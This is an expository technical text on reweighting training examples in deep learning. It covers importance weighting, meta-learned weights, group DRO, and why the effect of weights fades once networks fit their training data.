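A model's predictions alone cannot show whether a badly predicted example is rare or mislabelled. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, pointed out that favouring either high-loss or low-loss examples does not suit a dataset with both rare classes and wrong labels. They argued that correcting a biased training set is "inherently ill-defined" unless someone specifies the data on which the model should do well. Researchers who share this view compute each example's weight from a description of the data the model will be used on, which can be either a probability distribution or a small held-out set of trusted examples.

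### The importance-weighting identity

Let p(x, y) be the probability of an example in the training distribution and q(x, y) its probability in the target distribution. The average loss on the target is

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(θ; x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, y) gives

E_q[ℓ] = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(θ; x, y) = E_p[(q/p) ℓ]

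If p is the training distribution and q is the target distribution, the average of q/p times the loss over p equals the average loss over q. The ratio q/p is the importance weight, and it averages 1 over the training distribution.

Suppose the ten badly predicted examples in the running example, each with a loss of 2.3, are the rare class, and the 990 with a loss of 0.01 each are the common class. The weights depend on how common the rare class is in the target distribution.

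| Rare class in the target | Weight of a common example | Weight of a rare example | Average loss on the target | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 992 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.033 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 10 | 0.24 | 550 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 50 | 1.16 | 40 |

The last row is weighting by inverse class frequency, which is therefore correct when the classes are equally common in the target. If the rare class is even rarer in the target than in the training data, its examples should get less weight than under ERM, despite their high loss.

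Only the class shares matter here because the example assumes label shift, in which the mix of classes changes but the examples within each class look the same. In general, as Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, the ratio has two factors:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(y) / p(y)] · [q(x | y) / p(x | y)]

Anyone who knows the class shares in both distributions can compute the first factor. Researchers have to estimate the second factor, which compares the distributions of whole images or texts.

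The identity also applies to wrong labels. If 40% of the training labels are wrong and the target contains only correct ones, a mislabelled example has a weight of 0 because it never occurs in the target, and a correctly labelled one has a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A rare example with a weight of 50 and a mislabelled one with a weight of 0 can have the same high loss.

The identity holds only if every example that can occur in the target distribution can also occur in training. If the target includes ambulances and the training data contain none, reweighting cannot add them. The identity also applies to each fixed model, so it does not determine how much the weights will change training. Their effect becomes doubtful once a network fits all its data.

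### How large ratios inflate the variance

The weighted average has the right expectation however large the ratios are, but large ratios make it noisy. Write r for q/p. With n independent training examples, the variance of the weighted average is

(1/n) · (E_p[r²ℓ²] − E_q[ℓ]²)

The first term in the brackets equals E_q[rℓ²], so the variance is large when the target often produces examples that are rare in training. If the ratios are unrelated to the losses, n weighted examples give about as precise an estimate as n / E_p[r²] equally weighted ones. For the target with equal classes, E_p[r²] is 25, so 1,000 weighted examples give about the precision of 40 equally weighted ones, and the standard error is about five times as large as with equal weights.

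Small shifts in many features can do more damage than a large shift in one. Suppose that a feature has a normal distribution in training, and that in the target its mean is μ standard deviations higher. Then

E_p[r²] = exp(μ²)

Ten thousand examples are then worth about 3,700 after a shift of one standard deviation, 183 after two and about one after three. If 20 independent features each shift by only half a standard deviation, the exponent is 20 × 0.25 = 5, and the 10,000 examples are worth 67. This helps explain why importance weighting often does poorly on high-dimensional data, as Fang and colleagues note. Capping the ratios reduces the variance, but the weighted average no longer equals the average loss on the target.

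### Choosing weights by their held-out loss

A held-out set can also replace the ratio altogether. With M held-out examples whose losses are ℓⱼᵛ, the task is to find the weights for which the trained model does best on them:

w* = the weights w ≥ 0 that minimise (1/M) Σⱼ ℓⱼᵛ(θ*(w))

θ*(w) = the parameters that minimise Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

This is a two-level problem, because the outer minimisation depends on the result of the inner one. For the five measurements from the first section, four of 0 and one of 10, squared loss gives θ*(w) = 10w₅, where w₅ is the weight on the 10. The best w₅ is 0.5 if the held-out measurements average 5, and 0 if they average 0. ERM sets w₅ to 0.2 in both cases.

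The held-out measurements determine w₅ but not how the four measurements of 0 should share the remaining weight. With a large training set, there are far more weights than held-out examples, so many weightings can do equally well, and two-level training often ends with sparse ones. Solving the problem exactly also takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate weighting requires fully training a model.

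### One trial step at a time

Ren and colleagues avoid the repeated training by looking only one step ahead. At each step they draw a training batch and a held-out batch. They give every training example a provisional weight εᵢ and write down where a trial step with those weights would lead:

θ̂(ε) = θ − α Σᵢ εᵢ gᵢ

Let L_v be the average loss on the held-out batch and g_v its gradient. By the chain rule, the derivative of L_v(θ̂) with respect to εᵢ, at ε = 0, is

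−α g_v · gᵢ

More weight on example i lowers the held-out loss if its gradient has a positive inner product with the held-out gradient. The method sets negative products to zero and scales the rest to sum to one:

wᵢ = max(g_v · gᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(g_v · gⱼ, 0)

The method then uses these weights to take the actual gradient step from the original θ. If no example in the batch has a gradient whose dot product with the held-out gradient is positive, all the weights are zero.

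The exact derivative for the two-level problem is −g_v · H⁻¹gᵢ, which follows from Koh and Liang's influence formula. The trial step replaces H⁻¹ with α, so it ignores how much the other training examples would limit the change in the parameters.

In the example with five measurements, if the held-out measurements average 5, the held-out gradient at θ = 2 is −3. The measurement of 10 has a gradient of −8, so its product with the held-out gradient is 24. Each measurement of 0 has a gradient of 2 and a product of −6. Only the 10 has a positive product, so it gets all the weight and θ rises. Once θ passes 5, the signs reverse and the zeros get all the weight. With small steps, θ then moves back and forth around 5, and the 10 has all the weight about half the time. Its average weight is therefore close to 0.5, the solution of the two-level problem, although no single step uses that weight.

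In the last layer of a classifier, a training example gains weight if its features resemble those of a held-out example and both would correct the classifier in the same direction. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" resembles held-out photographs of dogs but would correct the classifier in the opposite direction, so its weight is zero.

The inner product also grows with the length of the example's gradient. If two examples have gradients equally aligned with the held-out gradient, one with a gradient of length 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one with length 0.01 and contributes 8,100 times as much to the parameter update. The method therefore gives high-loss examples far more influence than ERM does, provided that their gradients align with the held-out gradient.

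Ren and colleagues proved that the held-out loss never rises if the step size is small enough and each held-out batch contains the whole held-out set. They estimate that the method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

### How much the held-out images helped

In their first test, Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, using 5,000 training images and weights computed from a balanced held-out set of ten. When 9s outnumbered 4s by 200 to 1, the error rose by about 2%, far less than with inverse-frequency weights, balanced sampling or a method that picks the hardest examples of the common class.

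To test label noise, they corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With uniform noise, the wrong labels could be any class, and the held-out set had 1,000 clean images. With background noise, all the wrong labels were the same class, and the held-out set had ten clean images per class.

| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
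|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| ERM, then fine-tuning on the clean images | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Weights from held-out gradients | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

Random weights did almost as well as learned ones on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, although they contain no information about the target. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser that keeps the network from fitting the noise. Most of the improvement over ERM here therefore doesn't show that the held-out data identified good examples.

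The results with background noise are better evidence for learned weights, because random weights helped much less on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100. Even with this noise, the simple alternative of stopping ERM early and then fine-tuning on the clean images came close, reaching 85.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.22% on CIFAR-100. The learned weights did better by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

The method needed very few clean images. On CIFAR-10 with background noise, accuracy was only about 2% lower with 15 clean images in total, and using more than 100 did not improve it further. Ordinary fine-tuning needed around 1,000 clean images to match it.

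### Meta-Weight-Net

Ren and colleagues compute new weights for every batch and keep nothing from one batch to the next. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, instead learn a function V(ℓ; Θ) that turns an example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The function is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which can approximate almost any continuous curve. Training repeats three operations:

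1. Take a trial step on a training batch, with the weights that the current curve gives.
2. Compute the held-out loss after that step, and change Θ to lower it.
3. Take the real step with the new weights.

If β is the step size for Θ and n the size of the training batch, the second operation changes Θ by

(αβ/n) Σⱼ (g_v · gⱼ) · ∂V(ℓⱼ; Θ)/∂Θ

where g_v is now the held-out gradient after the trial step. The inner product is the same measure of agreement as before. If example j agrees with the held-out gradient, the curve rises at its loss, and every other example with a similar loss gains weight too.

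The learned curves took different shapes on different data. When the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, the curve rose with the loss, as it does in focal loss. With 40% uniform label noise, it fell as the loss increased, as it does in self-paced learning. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping-site photographs labelled from the sellers' text, it rose at low losses and fell at high ones. The held-out data determined the direction of the weighting, so nobody had to choose it in advance.

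Shu and colleagues compared the methods on imbalanced data with ten held-out images per class, and on noisy data with 1,000 held-out images.

| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, imbalance 100 | CIFAR-100, imbalance 100 | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform noise | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.36 | 38.32 | 68.07 | 51.11 |
| Focal loss | 70.38 | 38.41 | 75.96 | 51.19 |
| Class-balanced weights | 74.57 | 39.60 | – | – |
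| Self-paced learning | – | – | 86.41 | 46.31 |
| ERM, then fine-tuning on the held-out images | 71.33 | 41.83 | 80.47 | 52.49 |
| Ren and colleagues | 74.16 | 40.23 | 86.92 | 60.79 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 75.21 | 42.09 | 89.27 | 67.73 |

On the imbalanced data, Meta-Weight-Net beat the best simpler method by less than a point. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform label noise, where it reached 58.75% accuracy, compared with 50.81% for GLC, the next best method, which corrects the loss instead of weighting examples. When 40% noise swapped labels between similar classes, GLC did better, at 62.22% to Meta-Weight-Net's 58.64%.

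Learned weights can also lower accuracy when the training data needs no correction. On the clean, balanced CIFAR-100, ERM reached 70.50% accuracy, while Ren and colleagues' method reached 64.11%. Meta-Weight-Net nearly matched ERM, at 70.37%.

Meta-Weight-Net uses only the loss to weight an example, so it must give a rare example and a mislabelled one the same weight if their losses are equal. Du, Zhao and Li (2026) make this criticism in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* and add that the gradients for learning the weights are very noisy. They trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures, with real photographs as held-out data, and the signal-to-noise ratio was about ten times lower for the weighting network than for the classifier. A weighting network that used small batches and the raw images did no better than equal weights.

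Part of the cause is that a few examples take most of the weight. In batches of 64 or 256, one example received between a twentieth and a quarter of the total. When it receives a quarter, the effective sample size stays below 16 however large the batch. Du and colleagues used larger batches and gave the network more information, such as where an example lies relative to the training and held-out data. Across 15 settings, the two changes together raised accuracy by an average of 5.49% over training without selection. Either change alone helped little or not at all.

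### Dynamic importance weighting

Researchers can also estimate the ratio q/p during training. Classic importance weighting estimates it once from the raw inputs, then trains the model. Dynamic importance weighting, from 2020, re-estimates it in each batch from either the current network's internal features or the loss of each example, both of which are simpler than the raw inputs.

The original version uses a kernel, which measures how similar two examples are. An example gains weight if it resembles the held-out examples and loses weight if it resembles training examples that already have a lot of weight. The weights must be non-negative and average about 1. Finding the best weights requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every batch.

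Fang and colleagues argue that solving for the weights exactly is wasted effort, because the network's features and losses change at the next step. Their accelerated version stores a weight for every training example. Each time it uses an example, the method usually takes one gradient step from the stored weights and moves the result back within the allowed limits.

The method also works with other measures of mismatch. With the KL divergence, the distance from the target to the reweighted training distribution is

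KL(q ‖ r̂p) = E_q[ln(q/p)] − E_q[ln r̂]

where r̂ is the estimated ratio. The first term doesn't depend on r̂. The method therefore makes the average of ln r̂ on the held-out examples as large as possible, while keeping the average of r̂ on the training examples at 1.

The single gradient step makes the method usable on much larger datasets. On ImageNet, it cut the time per pass over the data by more than 95% compared with the 2020 version. Fang and colleagues could not complete training on ImageNet with that version, Meta-Weight-Net or the method of Ren and colleagues. With 40% of the labels wrong and 20,000 clean held-out images, the accelerated method reached 63.29% to 65.86% accuracy, depending on the measure of mismatch. Equal weights gave 57.66%, and training on the held-out images alone gave 11.60%. The comparison did not include random weights, which had done nearly as well as learned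 weights on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of noise, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the held-out data.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, when the held-out set shrank from 1,000 images to ten, the KL version's accuracy fell only from 87.05% to 86.14%, while the 2020 version's fell from 85.38% to 61.04%. These runs compared only losses, and ten low losses may be enough to show that high ones are unusual in the target, even though ten images give little information about the distribution of photographs. Like Meta-Weight-Net, a method that compares only losses can't separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. The version that compares internal features could in principle do so, but with the KL divergence it was less accurate than the loss-only version in all three noise settings that Fang and colleagues tried.

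### Language models and the choice of target

Held-out gradients are harder to use with large language models because their parameters have to be split across many processors. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DataFlex* that systems that split a model this way don't normally assemble the full gradient that many weighting methods need. Their software framework for controlling training data reconstructs this gradient only at intervals and reuses the resulting decisions over several steps. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt to estimate what the held-out loss would be after training on an example.

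The calculation also depends on the optimiser. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), a method for fine-tuning a model towards one task, writes the training step as the learning rate times P applied to the gradient, where the operator P represents the effect of an optimiser such as Adam. If P is treated as fixed, the derivative of the held-out loss with respect to an example's weight is proportional to −g_v · Pgᵢ. An example that lowers the held-out loss under plain gradient descent can therefore raise it under Adam.

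Developers of language models usually select and mix their data before training starts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* that developers must repeat this work whenever the model or the task changes, and that filtering often makes the data less diverse. Their method, ADAPT, keeps every example and uses similarity-based quality signals to reweight its loss during training by adjusting its learning rate. They report that ADAPT outperformed earlier selection, mixing and online methods across benchmarks with the same amount of computation, in both pretraining and instruction tuning.

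A more basic objection is that a general-purpose model has no single target. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists this among the main differences between language models and earlier networks, which usually served one application. If people use a model for several tasks, with a share λₖ for task k, the importance weight is

q/p = Σₖ λₖ (qₖ/p)

where qₖ is the distribution of task k. Suppose that a text is twice as common in one task as in the training data and half as common in another. Its weight can be anything from 0.5 to 2, and it equals 1 if the first task makes up a third of the use. The identity converts the shares into weights but gives no help in choosing the shares.

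*GRAPE*, a method for setting the mix of pretraining data, is based on the observation that models trained on a mix tuned for one task overfit to it and do substantially worse on other benchmarks. The method adjusts the weights of data sources and several target tasks together, giving priority to tasks that are harder to learn. The weights therefore depend on difficulty again, but of tasks instead of examples, and developers still have to choose which tasks to include.

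## Whether weights still matter once a network fits all its training data

Every method described so far assumes that changing the weights changes the trained model. This is true when the model cannot fit all its data. In the example of five measurements, four of 0 and one of 10, a single number θ has to approximate all five, so the weights determine where between 0 and 10 it ends up. A model with a separate parameter for each measurement could fit all five exactly, and any positive weights would give the same solution. Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so some researchers doubt that weights have a lasting effect on them.

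### How the log loss leads to the maximum-margin boundary

As mentioned earlier, the log loss has no minimum once a linear classifier gets every training example right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes instead. If some linear classifier can separate the two classes and the steps are small enough, the parameters after t steps are approximately

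θ(t) ≈ θ̂ ln t

where θ̂ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible. The starting point does not affect this direction.

Examples with the smallest margins matter most because the log loss has an exponential tail. For an example with a large positive output, both the loss and the size of its derivative are close to exp(−‖θ‖m), where m is the margin and ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. If one example has a margin of 1 and another has a margin of 1.5, the derivative for the closer example is 1.65 times as large when ‖θ‖ is 1 and 22,000 times as large when ‖θ‖ is 20, at which point only the closest examples still influence the boundary.

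Multiplying an example's loss by a weight w gives

w · exp(−‖θ‖m) = exp(−‖θ‖ (m − ln(w)/‖θ‖))

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w)/‖θ‖. A weight of 256 shifts the margin by 5.5 when ‖θ‖ is 1, by 0.55 when it is 10 and by 0.055 when it is 100. Since ‖θ‖ keeps growing, the effect of any fixed weight shrinks towards zero.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of why the effect of weights fades. For the linear case, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of an example, and that adding copies does not move the maximum-margin boundary. Weights may still change how fast training proceeds. *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting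 with a Universal Difficulty Measure* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues) concludes that giving hard examples more weight may speed up convergence.

The fading can take extremely long. Suppose there are only two examples, one at x = 1 with label +1 and one at x = −1 with label −1, and the classifier's output is ax + b. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0. Give the positive example a weight of 256 and use the exponential loss, exp(−y(ax + b)), which has the same tail as the log loss. If a and b start at 0 and the gradient steps are infinitely small, then after time t

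a + b = ln(1 + 512t)

a − b = ln(1 + 2t)

and the boundary is at −b/a.

| Time t | a | b | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.57 | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 2.77 | −0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.3 | 2.77 | −0.16 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 31.1 | 2.77 | −0.09 |

The weight pushes b up to half of ln 256, where it stays, while a grows with the logarithm of time. After a million units of time, or ten million steps of size 0.1, the boundary would still be 16% of the way from the middle to the negative example. A real training run may therefore never get close to the limit the theorem describes.

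Soudry and colleagues found similarly slow growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the length of the last layer's parameter vector only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. If the features had stayed fixed, doubling this length would have halved the effect of a weight.

### Cats and dogs with weights of up to 256

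The theorem covers linear classifiers, so Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights also fades in ordinary neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs with nine random seeds per weighting.

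Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, most weightings produced about the same share of dog labels as equal weights did. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings also agreed on the label of an individual test image, compared with 78% of the random seeds within one weighting.

For the 82%, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine seeds of each weighting, which removes much of the random variation, while the 78% compares single runs. Also, with only two labels, at least half of the models must agree on any image. The two percentages therefore do not show that weights matter less than random seeds. The stronger evidence is that, at the end of training, the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

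It is usually clear whether an image shows a cat or a dog, so one might expect a good classifier to ignore the weights anyway. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. With a weight of 256 on the label "dog", a cat image then has a weighted score of 0.05 × 256 = 12.8 for "dog" and 0.95 for "cat", so the classifier with the lowest weighted true risk would call every image a dog. The trained networks instead fitted all the labels, including the flipped ones, and the weights hardly changed the share of images they classified as dogs.

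Byrd and Lipton also tested whether common training choices restore the effect of the weights.

| Change to training | Result after 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the parameters | Weights had some effect |
| Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network | Weights had some effect in a residual network, which vanished without batch normalisation |
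| Dropout, which randomly sets hidden units to zero during training | Weights had little effect |
| Subsampling, which removes training images of one class | Predictions shifted towards the other class, and loss weights did not correct the shift |

The results for L2 regularisation and dropout fit the theory. An L2 penalty limits the length of the parameter vector, which keeps ln(w)/‖θ‖ from vanishing, while dropout does not penalise length. Batch normalisation is harder to explain because the last layer's parameters still grew large, and Byrd and Lipton do not settle on a mechanism.

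A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that weights have a significant effect early in training and that L2 regularisation, unlike dropout, restores some of that effect. But in its experiments, L2 regularisation helped only when the training data were balanced. People usually use weights because their data are imbalanced, so this result limits how far they can rely on mild regularisation.

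### A theorem for weights that change during training

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the sceptical result for fixed class weights to methods that recompute their weights at every step, as many in the earlier sections do. Its theorems cover any algorithm that gives each example a weight at each step and follows the weighted gradient, including most forms of DRO.

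The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient for example i is a multiple of its input xᵢ, so after any number of steps the parameters have the form

θ = θ₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

where θ₀ is the starting point. The weights affect only the numbers c₁ to cₙ along the way. Fitting all n examples gives n equations for these n numbers, and if the inputs are linearly independent, the equations have exactly one solution. Every weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore reaches the same parameters as ERM from the same starting point.

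Zhai and colleagues assume that the step size is small and that each example's weight settles at a positive value, which guarantees that the loss reaches zero. Under similar conditions, they prove that the predictions of a very wide, fully connected network trained with reweighting differ from those of ERM by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −¼. For the log loss without regularisation, their result holds only for linear models, where the parameters approach the maximum-margin direction. Their proof for wide networks does not carry over because it treats the network as nearly linear around its starting point, and under log loss the parameters move infinitely far from there.

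They also show that weak L2 regularisation is not enough to make weights matter much. If a wide network with squared loss still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. Weights can make a large difference only if regularisation is strong enough to prevent a close fit to the training data.

The theorem requires weights to stay positive, so it does not apply to some methods from the earlier sections, such as self-paced learning with a fixed threshold or a target-based method that consistently gives mislabelled examples a weight of zero. An example whose weight stays at zero drops out of the equations, and the model need not fit it. Removing a mislabelled example can therefore change the final model even if halving its weight cannot. This follows from the proof, but Zhai and colleagues did not test it.

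In a small experiment, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, using each of ERM, importance weighting and a form of DRO. All three methods reached the same parameters. They acknowledge that very wide networks may behave differently from ordinary ones, and that their theorems assume training without early stopping. But they cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods brought no significant gain over ERM in real applications, even with early stopping. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), also states that reweighting under distribution shift usually does not work as expected.

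### Stopping early

Weights affect the path of training more than its end point, so stopping early can preserve their effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Yize Zhao and Christos Thrampoulidis calculate how much weights change the order in which a network learns its classes. They replace the network with a product of two matrices, one for the examples' features and one for the classifier, and treat both as free parameters. Both matrices start with very small values and are trained to fit the centred class labels with squared loss.

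In this model, training learns one distinction between classes at a time. Each distinction corresponds to a singular value σ of the label matrix, which measures how much of the data depends on it, and the time needed to learn it is

T = 1/σ

in suitable units. Suppose that half of the classes are common, half are rare, and each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one. The singular value for telling common classes apart is then √R times as large as the one for telling rare classes apart. The delay between learning the first and last distinctions, divided by the time needed for the first, is

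√R − 1

If each example's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its class's frequency, the learning time becomes 1/(σλ), where λ is a factor that depends on the weights and is larger for rare classes. The relative delay falls to

√2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1

which never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Imbalance R | Relative delay with equal weights | Relative delay with weights |
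|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.29 |

With or without weights, the model ends up fitting the same labels, so only the timing changes.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same pattern in a small convolutional network trained on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, but could not tell the rare digits apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. The timing depended on which digits were rare, because 0 and 1 are easier to distinguish than 2 and 3, but with weighting the network learned the rare digits sooner in every combination they tried.

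The formulas describe only how fast the model fits its training examples. The model contains no input images, so it cannot predict accuracy on new ones, but in the MNIST experiment the weighted network's test accuracy on rare digits improved earlier. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* adds that long training on the unweighted loss can sometimes compensate for imbalance by making every example's loss very small.

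Stopping early can also leave a network with more errors. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, the validation error, measured on images outside the training set, fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000. Over the same period the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the growing parameters made the remaining wrong predictions more confident. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have preserved more of the weights' effect but resulted in more errors. Byrd and Lipton ask whether there is a principled way to choose the stopping time. In practice, one can keep the version of the model with the best weighted accuracy on validation data, as Wang and colleagues did.

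### Strong regularisation and group DRO

Another way to keep weights effective is to prevent the network from fitting its training data too closely. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) studies this with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. The groups must be defined in advance, for instance by class and background.

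Group DRO keeps a weight g_k for each group. After each step, it makes the update

g_k ← g_k · exp(ν · L_k)

where L_k is the group's average training loss and ν is a small constant, and then rescales the group weights to sum to one. Each example in group k gets the weight g_k/n_k, where n_k is the group's size. Suppose that ν is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 above another's. The ratio of their weights then grows by about 1% per step, and after 500 steps it has grown by a factor of 148.

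Once the network fits all its training data, the losses are close to zero, so the exponential factors are close to 1 and the weights stop changing. No group can have a high training loss when the average is tiny. For example, if a group makes up 1% of the data and the average loss is 0.0001, the group's own loss is at most 0.01. Sagawa and Hashimoto found that group DRO fails in large networks for this reason. The worst group's errors appear on new examples and can't be detected from the training loss.

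When they added a much stronger L2 penalty than usual, or stopped training early, group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. These gains are much larger than most in the earlier sections, but they depend on knowing the groups and giving up a perfect fit to the training data. This agrees with the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, in which regularisation matters only if it noticeably worsens the fit.

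The effect of the weights depends partly on the strength of the L2 penalty. If one penalty holds ‖θ‖ at 10 and a weaker one lets it reach 20, a weight of 256 shifts the margin by 0.55 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence because the importance weights are calculated from the target distribution, and that calculation doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. In practice, researchers have to tune the penalty on validation data that represent the target distribution.

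### Losses with slower-decaying tails

Wang and colleagues keep the perfect fit and change the loss. The effect of a weight fades under the log loss because of the exponential tail. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had shown that a large family of losses that decay faster than any polynomial also lead to the maximum-margin boundary, while losses with heavier tails do not. Wang and colleagues therefore use a loss that resembles the log loss for badly classified examples and becomes

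1/zᵅ

when the output z in favour of the correct label is above 1. Here α is a positive constant, often 1. Doubling the parameters divides every such loss by 2ᵅ, whatever its margin. The relative sizes of the losses stay the same, and so does the influence of the weights.

For separable data, they prove that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ / mᵢᵅ

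where mᵢ is the margin of example i. This limit depends on the weights. In the example with two points and a weight of 256, setting α = 1 makes the ratio of the two margins 256^(1/3), or about 6.3. The boundary settles at −0.73, close to the negative example, and stays there, whereas under the exponential loss it drifts back to 0.

The cube root makes ordinary importance weights too weak for this loss. Wang and colleagues analyse two clusters of examples, one for each class, with far more features than examples. If the common class has τ times as many examples as the rare one and the target contains both equally often, the importance weight for a rare example is τ. Their proof instead uses a weight of about τ³, or 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1. The error on balanced test data then approaches zero as the dataset grows, provided the clusters are far enough apart. Under the same conditions,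 the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one in eight if the imbalance is severe enough.

They tested the loss on neural networks trained past 100% training accuracy without regularisation. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The other was recognising hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, in which the four combinations of hair colour and sex had between 33 and 1,446 training images. On both tasks, importance weights gave significantly better test accuracy with the new loss than with the log loss, by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a higher power further improved accuracy with the new loss but left it largely unchanged with the log loss. The powers were 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA, below the theoretical value of 3, because larger powers made training unstable.

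These results show that interpolation alone does not make weights useless for classification, but not that the new loss is the best remedy. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and on CelebA it brought the log loss close to the new one. Adjusting the logits by class is another option. Adding an amount to a logit acts like a weight on the log loss, and its effect fades in the same way, but multiplying the logits by class-specific factors changes the final boundary. On cats and dogs, a loss that combines both adjustments was 2 percentage points more accurate than the loss of Wang and colleagues after extensive tuning. Changing the loss's tail doesn't apply to regression with squared loss, because the linear argument of Zhai and colleagues depends only on fitting every target exactly.

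### Resampling instead of reweighting

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing images of one class changed the predictions even though weighting the loss did not. This suggests resampling as an alternative to weighting, but the linear theory supports only undersampling. Undersampling removes examples from the common group, and these can include the points that determine the maximum-margin boundary. Oversampling repeats examples from the rare group, which leaves the boundary unchanged. The effect of oversampling should therefore fade once a network has trained for long enough, as the effect of weighting does, although this is an inference from the linear theory.

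Wang and colleagues found that the log loss with undersampling was a strong baseline on both of their tasks. However, undersampling shrinks the dataset. With ten times as many cats as dogs, balancing the classes means discarding 90% of the cats.

Oversampling can still outperform weighting because it makes the gradients less noisy. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) analyse this effect in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*. Suppose that a group makes up 10% of the training data and 60% of the target. Resampling draws it 60% of the time with a weight of 1, while reweighting draws it 10% of the time with a weight of 6. On average, the group contributes 0.6 times its squared gradient under resampling and 0.1 × 6² = 3.6 times under reweighting.

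Such noise can push training out of a good solution. An and colleagues construct a loss with two minima, one for each group, where the 60% group's minimum is better. Under their stability condition, stochastic gradient descent with reweighting can stay at this minimum only if the step size is at most 1/3, whereas resampling allows any step size up to 2. When training started next to the better minimum with a step size of 0.5, the reweighted run moved to the worse minimum after a few steps, while the resampled run stayed.

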